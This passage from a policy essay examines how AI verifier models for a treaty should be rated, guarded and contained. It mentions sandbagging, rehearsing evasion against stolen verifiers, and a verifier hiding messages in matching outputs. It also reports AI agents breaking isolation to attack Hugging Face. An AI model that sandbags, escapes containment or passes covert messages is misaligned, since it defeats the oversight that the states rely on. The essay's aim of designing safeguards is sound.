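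The bands in the example are only a few points wide, and nobody can measure a model that precisely. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide, which suggests a standard error of roughly 2 points. Suppose the scores of the verifier and the trailing state's best model have independent errors of that size. A verifier that scores 1 point lower than the state's model then has about a 36 per cent chance of being stronger. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the verifier would have to score about 4.7 points lower.

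In the example, a verifier for the trailing state's sites could then score no more than 157, which is below the public models' scores, so band B would disappear. Applying the same margin to public models would put a safe band A verifier at about 154. States would get much the same result more simply by treating band B as band C unless the gap between the trailing state and the public models was large.

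A single score hides differences between skills, so the testers should rate each important skill separately and apply the strictest custody band that any of the ratings calls for. They should fine-tune a copy of the verifier before testing it, because a thief would fine-tune a stolen one.

States keep their best models secret, partly because unreleased models are worth stealing. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, the security company CrowdStrike found that hacking linked to China rose by 150 per cent in 2024. This secrecy leads to errors on the safe side. If the trailing state secretly has a model at 165, a verifier at 164 is in band B but appears to be in band C, so the states guard it more strictly than they need to.

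The dangerous error is overstating a model's capability. A trailing state could claim to have a model at 166 so that the leader would install a verifier at 166 in the trailing state's data centre. Tests can expose this lie because a model cannot easily score above its ability on questions it has never seen, although it can deliberately score below it, which researchers call sandbagging. So the leader should install a verifier at a site only after the owner's own model has matched it in a secret test. This has the drawback of requiring the owner to reveal how good its model is, but an owner who doesn't want to do so could accept a weaker verifier instead.

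Hidden models harm the verifier's accuracy more than its custody. If the leader's best model secretly scores 172, a verifier at 166 is 6 points behind it, not the 1 point the inspecting state believes, so the state will trust the verifier's verdicts too much.

### Ratings that expire

A verifier that never changes moves to lower bands as other models improve. If every other model gained 15 points a year, the verifier at 170 would leave band D after 2.4 months, when the leader caught up with it. It would leave band C after 6.4 months and reach band A after 8.8. If the treaty slowed progress to 5 points a year, these steps would take 7, 19 and 26 months, and the states would have to maintain their strictest safeguards three times as long.

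Every upgrade starts this process again. Suppose the states install a new verifier every six months, always one point below the leader's best model. It enters in band C, falls into band B after 3.2 months and reaches band A after 5.6. About two weeks later the states replace it with another band C model, so their guards could almost never relax.

The states could also require each model to reach a minimum age before they install it. A model that was one point behind the leader six months ago is now about as good as the best public model and 8.5 points behind the new leader. If the states installed it now and replaced it in six months, it would be 16 points behind by then. A minimum age is easy to check and requires no scores, but it works only while public models keep improving at their present speed, and the verifier would be a poor judge of the newest models.

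A verifier's band can rise even if the model doesn't change. If a country with no model of its own joins the treaty, t falls to the level of the public models, and a verifier in band B moves to band C. Copies that were safe in every party's data centres would then have to be kept out of the new member's data centres. A treaty that required states to delete their strongest models would lower l, and could move a verifier from band C to band D. The parties should therefore re-rate their verifiers after each accession, change to the limits or major public release, and before each upgrade.

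Formal revision can be slow. The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 came out in 2011, and the first update since then is still in progress. NTI recommends that the document contain clear goals and responsibilities, and that technical methods go into lower-level guides, which the agency can update faster. An AI treaty could similarly fix the four definitions in its text and leave the scores to a technical committee. That committee would need the power to move a verifier out of a building within days, and neither state would readily agree to that.

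### Secret verifiers in the lowest band

The bands don't account for evasion value, which even a secret verifier at 157 has. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a replica of the inspection equipment and rehearse on it until an attack works reliably. With a stolen copy of the verifier, the state could also rehearse the evidence it planned to submit.

Where the concern is that a state could use a verifier to learn how to evade it, custody depends on who is inspecting whom. The leader can safely hold a weak verifier that checks the trailing state, and the trailing state can hold one that checks the leader, but neither should have access to the verifier that checks it. This conflicts with the need to keep records at home, which gives the state being checked custody of the verifier.

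A secret band A verifier in the monitored state's building therefore needs much stronger protection than its score alone would require, probably as much as a band C model at a neutral site. If the states cannot provide that, they would do better to publish the weights and plan for private testing.

### Containing the verifier itself

All these rules protect the verifier from people, but a capable verifier may also need watching, because a model that can find a hidden program in someone else's code may also find a flaw in the machines it runs on. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

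Much of the protection against theft also helps contain the verifier. An air gap, a slow link and a fixed format for verdicts limit both what a thief can take and what the verifier can do outside the room. A verifier in an isolated cluster does not need tools that let it send messages or change files, and the states should not install them.

Comparing the results of several clusters gives less protection than it seems to if every cluster runs the same model on the same evidence. The model could smuggle out a message by sending the same one from every cluster, and the results would still match. Running different models on the clusters would make this harder.

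The verifier should also have no power to act on its own findings. Baker and colleagues advise caution with inspection equipment that can also be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If a verifier could shut down a data centre whenever it reported a violation, someone who stole a copy could search for text that triggers a shutdown, and a false alarm could cut off a hospital's computers before anyone reads the record.

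Either state should be able to stop the verifier on its own at any time, but both should have to agree to restart it. If stopping it also required agreement, a government that believed the verifier was dangerous could be unable to stop it because the other government disagreed. A monitored state might abuse the power to stop it by interrupting an inspection, but the inspecting state would see from the missing verdicts that something was wrong.

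Verifiers become harder to contain with each band. Many people outside the treaty have already tested a public model in band A, and its failures are probably well known. A band D verifier would be more capable than anything its guards had dealt with, and secrecy would keep most outside experts from testing it. States that wanted a band D verifier would need to run it for months on invented records, in the same sealed site, before letting it read real ones.
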